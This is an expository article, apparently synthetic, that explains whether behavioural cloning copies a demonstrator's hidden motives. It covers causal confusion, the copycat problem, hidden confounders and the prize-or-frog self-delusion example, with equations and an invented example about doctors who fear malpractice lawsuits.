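# Whether imitation learning copies the demonstrator's hidden motives

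## What it would mean to copy a motive

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator is usually a person but sometimes another program, and the trained system is called the clone. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, cameras can record a person driving for weeks, but a formula that scores good driving is very hard to write. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the approach back to 1964. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), it now underlies most large-scale robot control. Language models also go through a version of it when they learn to predict human text.

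Demonstration records show what the demonstrator saw and did, but not why. A doctor's order for a scan looks the same in a hospital database whether the doctor suspected a bleed or feared a lawsuit. Experimenters need a testable definition of "taking on" a fear before they can determine whether a system trained on such orders does so, and if it does, whether the fear will show up in situations the records never covered.

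### How behavioural cloning works

The simplest and most common form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. Engineers collect pairs (s, a), where s is a situation, such as a camera image or a patient's file, and a is the action the demonstrator took in it. They then fit a policy, written π(a|s): a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that the N recorded actions become as probable as possible on average:

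maximise (1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A policy that gave a recorded action a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 on that pair, and one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.6. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the same objective as minimising the sum of log 1/π(a|s), and note that it is also the basis of language modelling, where the action is the next piece of text.

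Suppose 100 cases look identical in the record, and the demonstrator sent 70 of them for a scan. If the clone gives "scan" a probability p, its average score is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p). The slope, 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, so the best-scoring clone reproduces the demonstrator's rate exactly. The calculation uses only the counts, 70 and 30, so the result is the same whatever mix of reasons led to the 70 scans.

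Imitation learning works well for matching behaviour. Foster and colleagues proved that if the clone can express the demonstrator's policy, the clone's whole pattern of behaviour approaches the demonstrator's as the number of recorded runs grows. But their guarantee covers only the environment in which the demonstrator made the recordings.

### Why low held-out error settles little

Engineers usually test a clone by holding back some demonstrations from training and measuring how well the clone predicts them. Low error on this held-out set means the clone predicts the demonstrator well in the kinds of situation the demonstrator got into. Once deployed, the clone may encounter other kinds of situation. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can arise in two ways.

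A clone can depart from its demonstrator's behaviour through its own mistakes. A driving clone that drifts towards the kerb sees a view that no competent driver ever recorded, and it may handle that view badly and drift further. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) restates the classical analysis, in which the clone's performance shortfall relative to the demonstrator can grow as T²ε, where ε is the error per step and T is the number of steps. Doubling the length of a drive can therefore quadruple the shortfall. Foster and colleagues showed that this analysis is too pessimistic for many modern clones. The shortfall grows only linearly with T when the clone is trained with the logarithmic objective, the demonstrator is deterministic and one network is shared across all steps.

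The surroundings can also change without any mistake by the clone, as when a hospital adopts a new instrument or a legislature passes a new law. A clone that predicted very well in its training domain can then be brittle, as *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) puts it, because it relied on correlations that need not hold elsewhere. A standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, is a driving clone that brakes when it sees the brake light on its own dashboard.

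*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows that a policy with low error on held-out demonstrations can still fail on a real robot. Cowling trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a cheap robot arm, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 runs on the real arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest pose, a failure that no held-out demonstration can contain, because the demonstrator always moved. The ranking was reversed partly because the error scores covered different lengths of time for different policies. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11 after 200 demonstrations) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of their runs.

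Held-out error can also mislead in the other direction. In simulated manipulation tasks, Park and Levine found that clones generally kept or improved their success rate while their held-out loss got steadily worse. Held-out error is still useful. Among the runs of one of Cowling's policies in which the arm started moving, lower error was strongly associated with success (a rank correlation of −0.81). But it is informative about situations that resemble the records, and a change in the law governing a hospital would create one that doesn't.

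### Motives, biases and anxieties

A motive, here, is whatever makes a demonstrator's choices depend on an outcome, such as helping a patient or avoiding blame. This functional definition assumes nothing about feelings. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a formal version for intentions. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He foresaw both outcomes, but the money was a reason for the fire and the car's destruction was a side effect.

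A bias is a systematic error. A doctor who missed a bleed last year may now overestimate the danger in every headache and order too many scans. A doctor who fears lawsuits also orders too many scans, and the two may be indistinguishable in the records. They behave differently when conditions change. Immunity from lawsuits would not reduce the first doctor's scans, but good figures on how often headaches signal a bleed might.

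An anxiety shifts many choices at once. For *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 128 emergency physicians in Türkiye. Those more anxious about malpractice suits scored higher on a combined measure of extra tests, scans, consultations, paperwork and hospital admissions (r = 0.383). They were not significantly more inclined to avoid risky patients or procedures. The doctors volunteered and rated themselves, so the survey cannot show that anxiety caused the extra tests, but it does suggest what copying an anxiety would involve. Unlike a copied bias about headaches, which skews one estimate, a copied anxiety would link a clone's otherwise unrelated choices, perhaps including some that the records never showed.

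Real demonstrators mix all of this together. Standard imitation methods assume someone who maximises average results and responds only to the present situation, whereas people are sensitive to risk and carry their past experience into each decision, as Muni, Derman and colleagues point out in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*

### An invented example: scans and lawsuits

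In an invented example, doctors at a hospital order a scan in 70% of uncertain cases. Medical need accounts for 50 percentage points and fear of lawsuits for the other 20. Engineers train a clone on these orders, then install it in a place where doctors cannot be sued, and the files it reads include this fact. The original doctors would scan 50% of uncertain cases if they moved there. Training might have produced any of four clones, all with low held-out error.

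| Clone | What it learned | Scan rate in the old records | Scan rate where nobody can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The overall rate | 70% | 70% |
| Motive-copying | Medical need, plus a margin that depends on liability | 70% | 50% |
| Phrase-following | To scan when the note contains a certain phrase | About 70% | Anything from almost none to almost all |
| Blame-avoiding | To choose whatever exposes it least to blame | 70% | 50%, if lawsuits are the only blame it avoids |

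The phrase-following clone relies on a phrase such as "rule out haemorrhage", which the doctors type after they have decided to scan. The phrase predicts the order almost perfectly in the records, but in use the clone has to decide before anyone has written the note. Whatever the law on lawsuits, the clone will scan almost nobody when the phrase is missing, and almost everybody if the new hospital prints the phrase on every form.

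The blame-avoiding clone's motive affects more than its scan orders. If asked to write up a case, the clone might word the note defensively, listing every warning given and hedging every finding. That alone would be weak evidence of the motive, because the clone could have copied the style without the motive. More than four-fifths of the Turkish physicians said that worries about malpractice influenced their record-keeping, so a clone trained on notes like theirs would see plenty of defensive prose. Defensive wording would be much better evidence if it came and went with the risk of blame, or if it appeared in a task for which the records offered nothing to copy.

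The training objective cannot distinguish the averaging clone from the motive-copying clone. Let L be 1 where patients can sue and 0 where they cannot. Every recorded case comes from the old hospital, where L = 1, so the objective is a sum of terms of the form log π(a|s, L = 1) and does not include π(scan|s, L = 0). Two policies that agree wherever L = 1 get the same score, whatever they do elsewhere. Which clone training produces must therefore depend on something other than the fit to these records, such as which rules the network learns most easily or what it has learned about lawsuits from other data.

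The example has a real counterpart in the United States military. Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on base, but their dependents can, and so can active-duty patients treated at civilian facilities. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how immunity affects treatment. They found about 5% less inpatient spending and no measurable harm to patients. The effect was concentrated in diagnosis, with 22% less diagnostic testing for patients who could not sue, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The invented drop from 70 to 50 is somewhat larger, at 29%.

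In obstetrics, the same two economists found the opposite effect. Doctors with immunity performed about 4% more caesarean sections, as MD+DI reported in *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* Gruber's explanation is that doctors who worry about harm from their own interventions may treat less. If he is right, fear of lawsuits can reduce treatment as well as increase it, and a clone that had learned to do more of everything whenever doctors can be sued would have copied one effect of the fear without copying the fear itself.

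### The test for a copied motive

A clone has copied a motive if its choices change as the demonstrator's would when the circumstances that engage the motive change. In symbols, let c be the original circumstances and c′ the altered ones. The test compares the demonstrator's change,

π_demonstrator(a|s, do(c′)) − π_demonstrator(a|s, do(c)),

with the same difference for the clone. In the invented example the doctors' change is −20 points, the averaging clone's is 0 and the motive-copying clone's is −20. Only the change counts. A clone that went from 60% to 40% would have copied the fear of lawsuits even though it had learned the medicine imperfectly.

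The notation do(c) means that someone sets the circumstance from outside, so it is no longer evidence about its usual causes. This matters because places without lawsuits tend to differ in other ways. Active-duty soldiers are healthier than the general population, so a clone that scanned them less might be responding to their health rather than to the absence of lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber partly addressed this by studying base hospital closures, which moved patients from care without a right to sue into care with one.

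The test is based on an account of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). On that account, an agent would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects, provided it could learn of the change. A thermostat fails this condition because it would carry on as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. Most trained policies also fail, because their parameters no longer change after training, and *Discovering Agents* counts the training process as the agent instead. A clone with fixed parameters can still pass the present test, but only if its policy already contains a response to liability and its input shows that the law has changed. If the input omits the change, the test is uninformative.

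Ward and colleagues turned the idea into a purely behavioural check and tried it on existing systems. One was a game-playing agent trained on levels that always had a coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin alone was not its goal. Ward and colleagues also asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By their criterion, GPT-4 had intended its first reply to get an ambulance there.

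In their most instructive case, the check misfires. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to the danger than because it had intended the user to learn the recipe, which is what the check implies if taken at face value. Telling a medical clone that nobody can sue might likewise draw its attention to lawsuits as well as remove the threat of them. A careful experimenter would therefore announce the immunity in several ways and include decisions such as caesareans, where fear of lawsuits seems to work in the opposite direction.

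The other half of the comparison, how the demonstrator would have changed, is often harder to establish because natural experiments like the military one are rare.

### Represented and operative motives

Language models complicate this because they can describe motives as well as act. A motive is represented if the clone encodes it internally when predicting or describing someone, and operative if it changes the clone's own choices, including in new situations. For example, fear of lawsuits would be represented but not operative if a medical language model could explain that frightened doctors order too many scans, but its own scan rate stayed at 70% in the hospital without lawsuits.

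Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, provide a clear case of a model representing a motive. They gave Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, a story about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing for services never provided. They then used linear probes, simple detectors trained on a network's internal activity, to measure which motives the model attributed to the physician. On their scale, 0 corresponds to texts that state an opposing motive and 1 to texts that state the motive itself. When the physician reported the colleague internally or to the authorities, the reading for intent to harm was 0.10 to 0.16. When the story said outright that the physician wanted to harm the colleague, it rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. Pushing the model's internal activity along the probed direction also raised its ratings of the physician's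 malice. This suggests that the encoding affects what the model says about a character, but it doesn't indicate that the model itself wants to harm anyone.

A model can represent a variable that bears directly on a decision without that representation controlling the decision. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, in which people take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model, they found an internal direction that separated paper outcomes from settled ones, including in prompts they had not used to find it. They then added that direction to the model's activity while it chose how much to bet, trying several strengths and both signs. The median change in the bet was zero every time, so being able to read the variable did not let them control the bets. But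 the same kind of push barely changed the answers even when the model only had to label an outcome as paper or settled. The push may have been too weak, or the model may use the information by another route.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a language model navigating a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. Information about the model's position was often easier to read from its internal activity than from its moves. In three cases the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that a wall blocked a certain direction, but still moved that way.

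The training objective explains such gaps. A model predicts text about frightened doctors better if it encodes their fear, so training favours that encoding. But the objective doesn't require the same encoding to influence the model's decisions in other roles. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a parallel point about emotions, that a model could learn from human text how fear, anger and shame relate to one another without having a similar system of emotions itself. Conversely, a small network that reads a patient's file and a liability flag could pass the test for a copied motive without being able to describe anyone's fear.

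The distinction between representing a motive and acting on it is smallest for a clone whose only job is to issue the doctor's next order, because predicting the order and giving it are the same computation. Any fear the clone encodes to predict the doctor will also affect the orders it gives. It is harder to say whether that fear would still have any effect if the clone were doing a different job under its own name.

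## Causal confusion, or right actions learned from the wrong cues

The phrase-following clone in the invented hospital ordered the right scans for a reason that no doctor had. De Haan and colleagues called this failure causal confusion. A causally confused clone relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but does not cause them. Fear of missing a bleed leads a doctor to order a scan when there are signs of a bleed. A clone that ignores those signs has not copied the fear, however closely its orders match the doctor's.

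### The brake light and the causal graph

The full brake-light example compares two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Clone A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, including the brake light, while Clone B sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only Clone B can drive, so the extra information has made Clone A worse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 frames of video contain 20 stretches of braking, each ten frames long, and that the brake light lags the pedal by one frame. A clone that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver in 960 frames. It is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the frame just after each stretch ends. When the clone drives, however, it never brakes, because the light stays off until something presses the pedal.

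De Haan and colleagues explain the failure with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Let Xₜ be everything visible at time t, made up of separate variables, and let Aₜ be the driver's action. The previous state and action influence every variable in Xₜ. Some of those variables, such as a pedestrian in the road, influence Aₜ. Those that don't, such as the light, are called nuisance variables. The two kinds are still correlated because they share past causes. A pedestrian who stepped out a moment ago is probably still there, and also made the driver brake, which turned on the light. Once the clone is driving, the previous actions are its own instead of the driver's, and the correlation no longer holds.

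The do(x) notation expresses the difference. In the invented recordings, the driver brakes in 180 of the 200 frames with the light on, so p(brake | light on) = 0.9. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would ignore it and brake in 20% of the frames with the light on, so p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.2.

The two quantities differ here because the light is considered alone. Every cause of the driver's action in this graph is visible in the image, so p(A|X) and p(A|do(X)) would be equal if a clone used the whole image and the recordings contained plenty of every combination of variables. But only 20 of the 1,000 frames show a reason to brake while the light is still off, and getting those frames wrong adds little to a clone's training loss. Other combinations never occur in the recordings, so the training objective does not determine what the clone does in those cases.

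### Tests with the previous action added

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the input of five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action was an extra number in the input for MountainCar and Hopper, and a small digit on the screen in the games. For comparison, other clones received random noise instead of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary screen in the games. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward.

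All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison clones' scores approached the demonstrator's. The clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the comparison clone but played worse.

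The experimenters planted the misleading cue themselves, so these tests show that causal confusion can happen, but not how common it is. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduced results from Wang and colleagues, who trained clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both clones saw the current overhead view, but only one also saw the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
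|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The clone with history predicted the demonstrator better but drove only about half as far. The collision counts vary too much to be reliable evidence on their own. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data, probably doesn't explain the result, because it would normally make held-out predictions worse. The table shows the symptoms of causal confusion, but not which cue the clone was using.

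### Choosing among 2ⁿ causal graphs

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed in 2019 has two stages. If the input has n variables, each may or may not be a cause of the demonstrator's action, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. With 30 variables that is more than a billion, far too many to train a network for each. They trained a single network to cover them all. A candidate graph is a list G of n ones and zeros, and the policy for that graph is

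π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

The symbol ⊙ means that each variable is multiplied by its entry in G, which hides variables marked zero from the network. The network also receives G, which identifies the hidden variables. Training draws a new G at random each time, so one network learns to act on any subset of its inputs, including everything except the brake light.

In the second stage, the engineers choose G in one of two ways. With expert queries, they collect the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask the demonstrator what to do in them, and favour the graphs whose policies match the answers. With trial runs, they run the candidate policies and favour the graphs whose policies earn the most reward. Testing every graph would take too long, so they use a linear model to estimate how much including each variable helps or hurts.

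On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, they led the method to keep the ball and the paddles and discard the digit. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but failed on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables. When the experimenters mixed MountainCar's three input numbers, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera images mix variables in the same way, so for the games another network first had to split each image into 30 or 50 variables.

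The choice between queries and trial runs matters more for motives than it did for these tasks. Expert queries help find the demonstrator's reasons, while trial runs help find whatever earns reward. In these tests the two were largely the same, because the demonstrators had been trained on the same reward. They would differ for doctors who fear lawsuits. If the reward were patients' health minus the cost of treatment, trial runs might favour a clone that ignored the risk of a lawsuit. That clone might well be a better doctor, but it would copy the doctors less faithfully, since the risk did influence their decisions.

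### The copycat problem

A common form of causal confusion arises without a planted cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes for many frames, the light turns green, and the driver accelerates for many more. A clone that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only in the frame in which the light changes, but on the road it would wait forever. Wen and colleagues called this the copycat problem, and expected it wherever the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the clone can infer the last action from its recent observations.

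They looked for it in clones that controlled six simulated robots using the current and previous positions of the joints. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were more predictable than the demonstrators' for all six robots. For the Hopper robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the demonstrator and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable a clone was relative to its demonstrator, the worse it tended to perform. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating an earlier movement, and some clones of a running robot never left their starting position.

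They trained a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the clone's internal summary of what it saw. They trained the clone to produce summaries from which the adversary could not recover that action. But erasing every trace of the previous action would also erase much of what the clone needs, because the next action is usually similar. They therefore gave the adversary the correct next action too, so the clone had to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action did not already reveal. In Hopper, this raised the clone's reward from 293 to 683, although its error on held-out demonstrations grew about tenfold. A further penalty on the amount of information in the summary raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. The method did not yet significantly improve results with camera images.

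Some newer systems rely too little on past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on three simulated tasks. Older regression policies, which output a single best action, still copied past actions too much. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, chose actions that depended on earlier actions much less than the demonstrator's did. Torne and colleagues improved the diffusion policies by training them to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones, which is almost the reverse of the 2020 remedy.

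In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that language models acting over many turns have a related tendency to imitate their own earlier replies, which is stronger when the transcript is longer, even if the state of the task is the same. The mechanism may differ, since these models seem to treat their old replies as examples to follow.

Causal confusion could be mistaken for copied anxiety. Suppose a doctor who has just missed a bleed orders scans for every patient for a week. A model trained to imitate the doctor might learn to order a scan whenever the last order was a scan. It would produce the same anxious-looking runs of scans, but a missed bleed would not trigger one.

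### Asking the demonstrator what mattered

More recent remedies collect extra information from people while they demonstrate. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker in *GABRIL*, on the theory that people look at what matters to their decisions. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of people driving in a simulator. They used the gaze data to make a soft-edged mask for each image, then trained the network with the usual objective plus a penalty that grew as its internal activity departed from the mask. The clone needs no eye tracker after training.

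Averaged over the games, GABRIL scored 13.0% higher than plain behavioural cloning on ordinary screens and 27.1% higher on screens that also displayed the previous action. In the driving simulator the gain was about 8%. The paper's abstract gives larger figures, 179% and 76%, because it compares GABRIL's gain with the gains from other methods. Using gaze did not always recover all of the lost score. In the game DemonAttack, displaying the previous action cut the plain clone's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised it only to 437. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design the method for the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is spread over time rather than on the screen.

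Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, asked people to point out the relevant objects. In their example, a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the left, the robot can reach for the cup, for a point 10 cm to the right of the bowl, or for any weighted average of the two. All of these rules fit every demonstration perfectly. If someone then moves the bowl 20 cm, a robot that weights the two rules equally will miss the cup by 10 cm.

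With CIVIL, the demonstrator sticks small coded markers on the objects that matter and names them aloud. Software blanks out the rest of each training image, and the robot learns to extract the marked positions and other useful features from what remains. Another network learns to find the same features in full images, so the robot can work without markers or spoken prompts after training.

Ten people tried both approaches. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Robots trained with CIVIL put a cup under a coffee machine in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning. The study was small, with nine test arrangements and three training runs per method, and eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before. In a simulated task, CIVIL almost always picked up a block from the middle of the table, where no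 demonstration had placed it, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from extra recordings of the block in random positions, labelled with its location. People can also name an irrelevant object or forget to mark an important one.

A marker shows which object mattered but not what the person wanted to achieve with it, although Dai and colleagues describe their method as teaching robots why people act. Gaze has the same limitation, since a doctor worried about a bleed and one worried about a lawsuit might both stare at the same line in a patient's file. These methods can rule out a clone that relies on the wrong line, but they cannot tell the two doctors apart.

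### What matching actions say about reasons

In the brake-light and Pong examples, the demonstrator's real reasons were in the input. The pedestrian was visible through the windscreen, and the ball was on the screen. The clones still relied on other cues, and the problem is harder when the record omits the reason. In Pong, the clone that better matched held-out actions played worse. Close agreement with a demonstrator's recorded actions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a clone acts for the demonstrator's reasons.

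Better evidence comes from changing one cue at a time. An experimenter could show the driving clone a pedestrian with the brake light off, then an empty road with the light on. Passing that test would not show that the clone shares the demonstrator's motive. For example, the averaging clone in the invented hospital might read every symptom correctly and still scan 70% of uncertain cases where nobody can sue.

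### Whether more data and larger models help

Broader data ought to reduce causal confusion, because a cue that often fails in the records is a poor predictor. There is good evidence for this. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained almost 200 policies with different amounts of data and history. When demonstrations were scarce, long histories lowered success at pushing a T-shaped block and at a task called square. With four times as much data, this drop shrank, and in the square task it was no longer statistically significant. The choice of network also mattered, and one common design largely failed with long histories. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the remaining failures, but add that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

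A large dataset is not enough to prevent this confusion. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million recorded episodes from many separate sources. In a simulator, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks came from different parts of the dataset, with different surroundings, so a policy could guess the task from the scene and ignore the instruction.

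Xing and colleagues worked out how strong such a link can be. Take two sets of recordings that share no camera angles and no tasks. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each fully determines the other), the link between angle and task is

4/(C + 4),

where C measures the variety within the sets, as the sum of the entropies of angle and task in each. If each set has one angle and one task, C is 0 and the link is complete. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, combined freely, C is 8 bits and the link falls to one third. Recording more episodes of the same kinds leaves C unchanged.

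They then tested this on a real robot arm with π₀, a general-purpose robot model. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle, and tested it with the angles swapped. It succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, it succeeded 75% of the time. But more variety can also make performance worse. In a simulated test with another model, they increased the number of camera angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle, and success in unfamiliar combinations dropped to zero.

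More data can also fail to help for reasons unrelated to misleading cues. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports an experiment in which a clone plays a table game by moving a peg to hit a ball. Increasing the demonstrations about 60-fold, from 80,000 time steps to 5 million, barely changed the clone's results against its opponent. The authors had already seen a clone of human players drift to the edges of the board, which they attributed to collisions that pushed the peg into places the players never visited. The network had only two layers of 64 units, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

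Researchers do not always separate these explanations. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) names causal confusion as the cause of the gap between driving models' scores on recorded data and their performance in simulation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking data coverage, history length, training choices and changes in the surroundings before blaming imitation itself.

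There is less evidence on model size than on data. π₀ had already trained on large robot datasets, and it still followed the camera angle instead of the instruction. But Xing and colleagues did not compare different sizes of the same model, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test size either. A larger network may better fit the few frames in which a driver brakes before the light comes on. It has no such advantage when the bowl never moves relative to the cup, because reaching for either object fits every demonstration.

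## When the demonstrator's reason is missing from the record

The recording in the brake-light example showed the pedestrian who made the driver brake, but the files in the invented hospital don't record the doctors' fear of lawsuits. Statisticians call an unrecorded variable a hidden confounder if it influences both the demonstrator's actions and something else in the data. Such a variable can mislead a clone even if the clone is trained on unlimited data in the best possible way.

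### What makes a variable a hidden confounder

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) starts from a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Two variables share an unobserved confounder if the same background factor appears in both equations. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

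The same difficulty arises when a cause is in the model but missing from the record. In their example, drones film a motorway from above. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver behind is watching. In a simplified version, Z is what the drone sees, L is the tail light, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Accelerating is right when Z = L and wrong otherwise. The driver sees both and is always right. In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time whatever the value of Z, so a clone that reproduces the footage perfectly is right half the time.

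*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives a similar case, in which the recordings omit the speed limit and the clone tends towards the average of the demonstrator's speeds.

A clone can sometimes match the demonstrator's results even when a variable is missing from the record. Zhang and colleagues proved that a clone can match those results if it sees everything the demonstrator acted on and no hidden factor links the action to the outcome. It can also match them without seeing everything if the missing variable affects the outcome only through the action. Fear of lawsuits might be such a variable if the outcome is patients' health. The averaging clone would then match the doctors' average results in the same hospital without copying the fear.

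### Private knowledge, disturbances and motives

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two kinds of hidden confounder. They write the recorded action as

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ.

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, uₜᵒ is something the demonstrator knows but the record omits, and uₜᵋ is a disturbance the demonstrator does not observe. In the paper's example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the dataset lacks. Operating costs then shift the actual ticket prices in ways the staff could not foresee. A good clone should respond to the seasons as the staff did but not treat the cost fluctuations as part of their strategy.

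An intention counts as private knowledge because the demonstrator's choice depends on it. An anxiety the doctor is unaware of also counts. "Observable to the expert" is an awkward label for such an anxiety, but the equation only requires that the variable affect the decision, and an unnoticed fear can still determine which headaches lead to a scan. Zhang and colleagues allow for this when they say that demonstrators may be optimising something subconsciously. A slip of the hand that ticks the wrong box counts as a disturbance.

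Moods are harder to classify. Shao and colleagues assume that disturbances average zero and that those far enough apart in time are independent. They treat any constant influence as part of the policy. A fear that has led to extra scans for years would therefore be part of the policy, while a bad mood that is gone by the next day could look just like a disturbance.

Awareness matters because engineers can ask demonstrators about motives they know they have. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know what drives their choices. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of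 homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw the same choices were less accurate.

These results count against the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's influential view that people mostly make up explanations afterwards. But the attributes were on the screen, and about half of the participants in the home studies relied on just one. Reporting that kitchens mattered most is much easier than reporting that a lawsuit five years ago still affects every scan order.

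### The prize-or-frog problem

A clone that lacks the demonstrator's private knowledge can draw false conclusions from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box opened and o the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows θ always opens the right one:

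P(θ) = 1/2, and P(a|θ) = 1 if a = θ, otherwise 0.

Someone who watches the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is by Bayes' rule:

P(θ=1|a=1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

It follows that P(o=+1|a=1) = 1. This is correct, because the expert's choice really is evidence about the prize.

Now a clone with the same probabilities has to choose without access to θ. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the clone picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it calculates a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If box 1 contains the frog, the clone observes an outcome to which its model gave a probability of zero.

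The remedy is to treat the clone's choice as an intervention. Let Q(a) be the probability that the clone picks box a. Since the clone does not know where the prize is, Q(a) is the same for both values of θ and cancels:

P(θ|do(a)) = Q(a)P(θ) / Σ Q(a)P(θ′) = P(θ) = 1/2.

The predicted chance of a prize is then

P(o=+1|do(a)) = Σ P(o=+1|θ, a)P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

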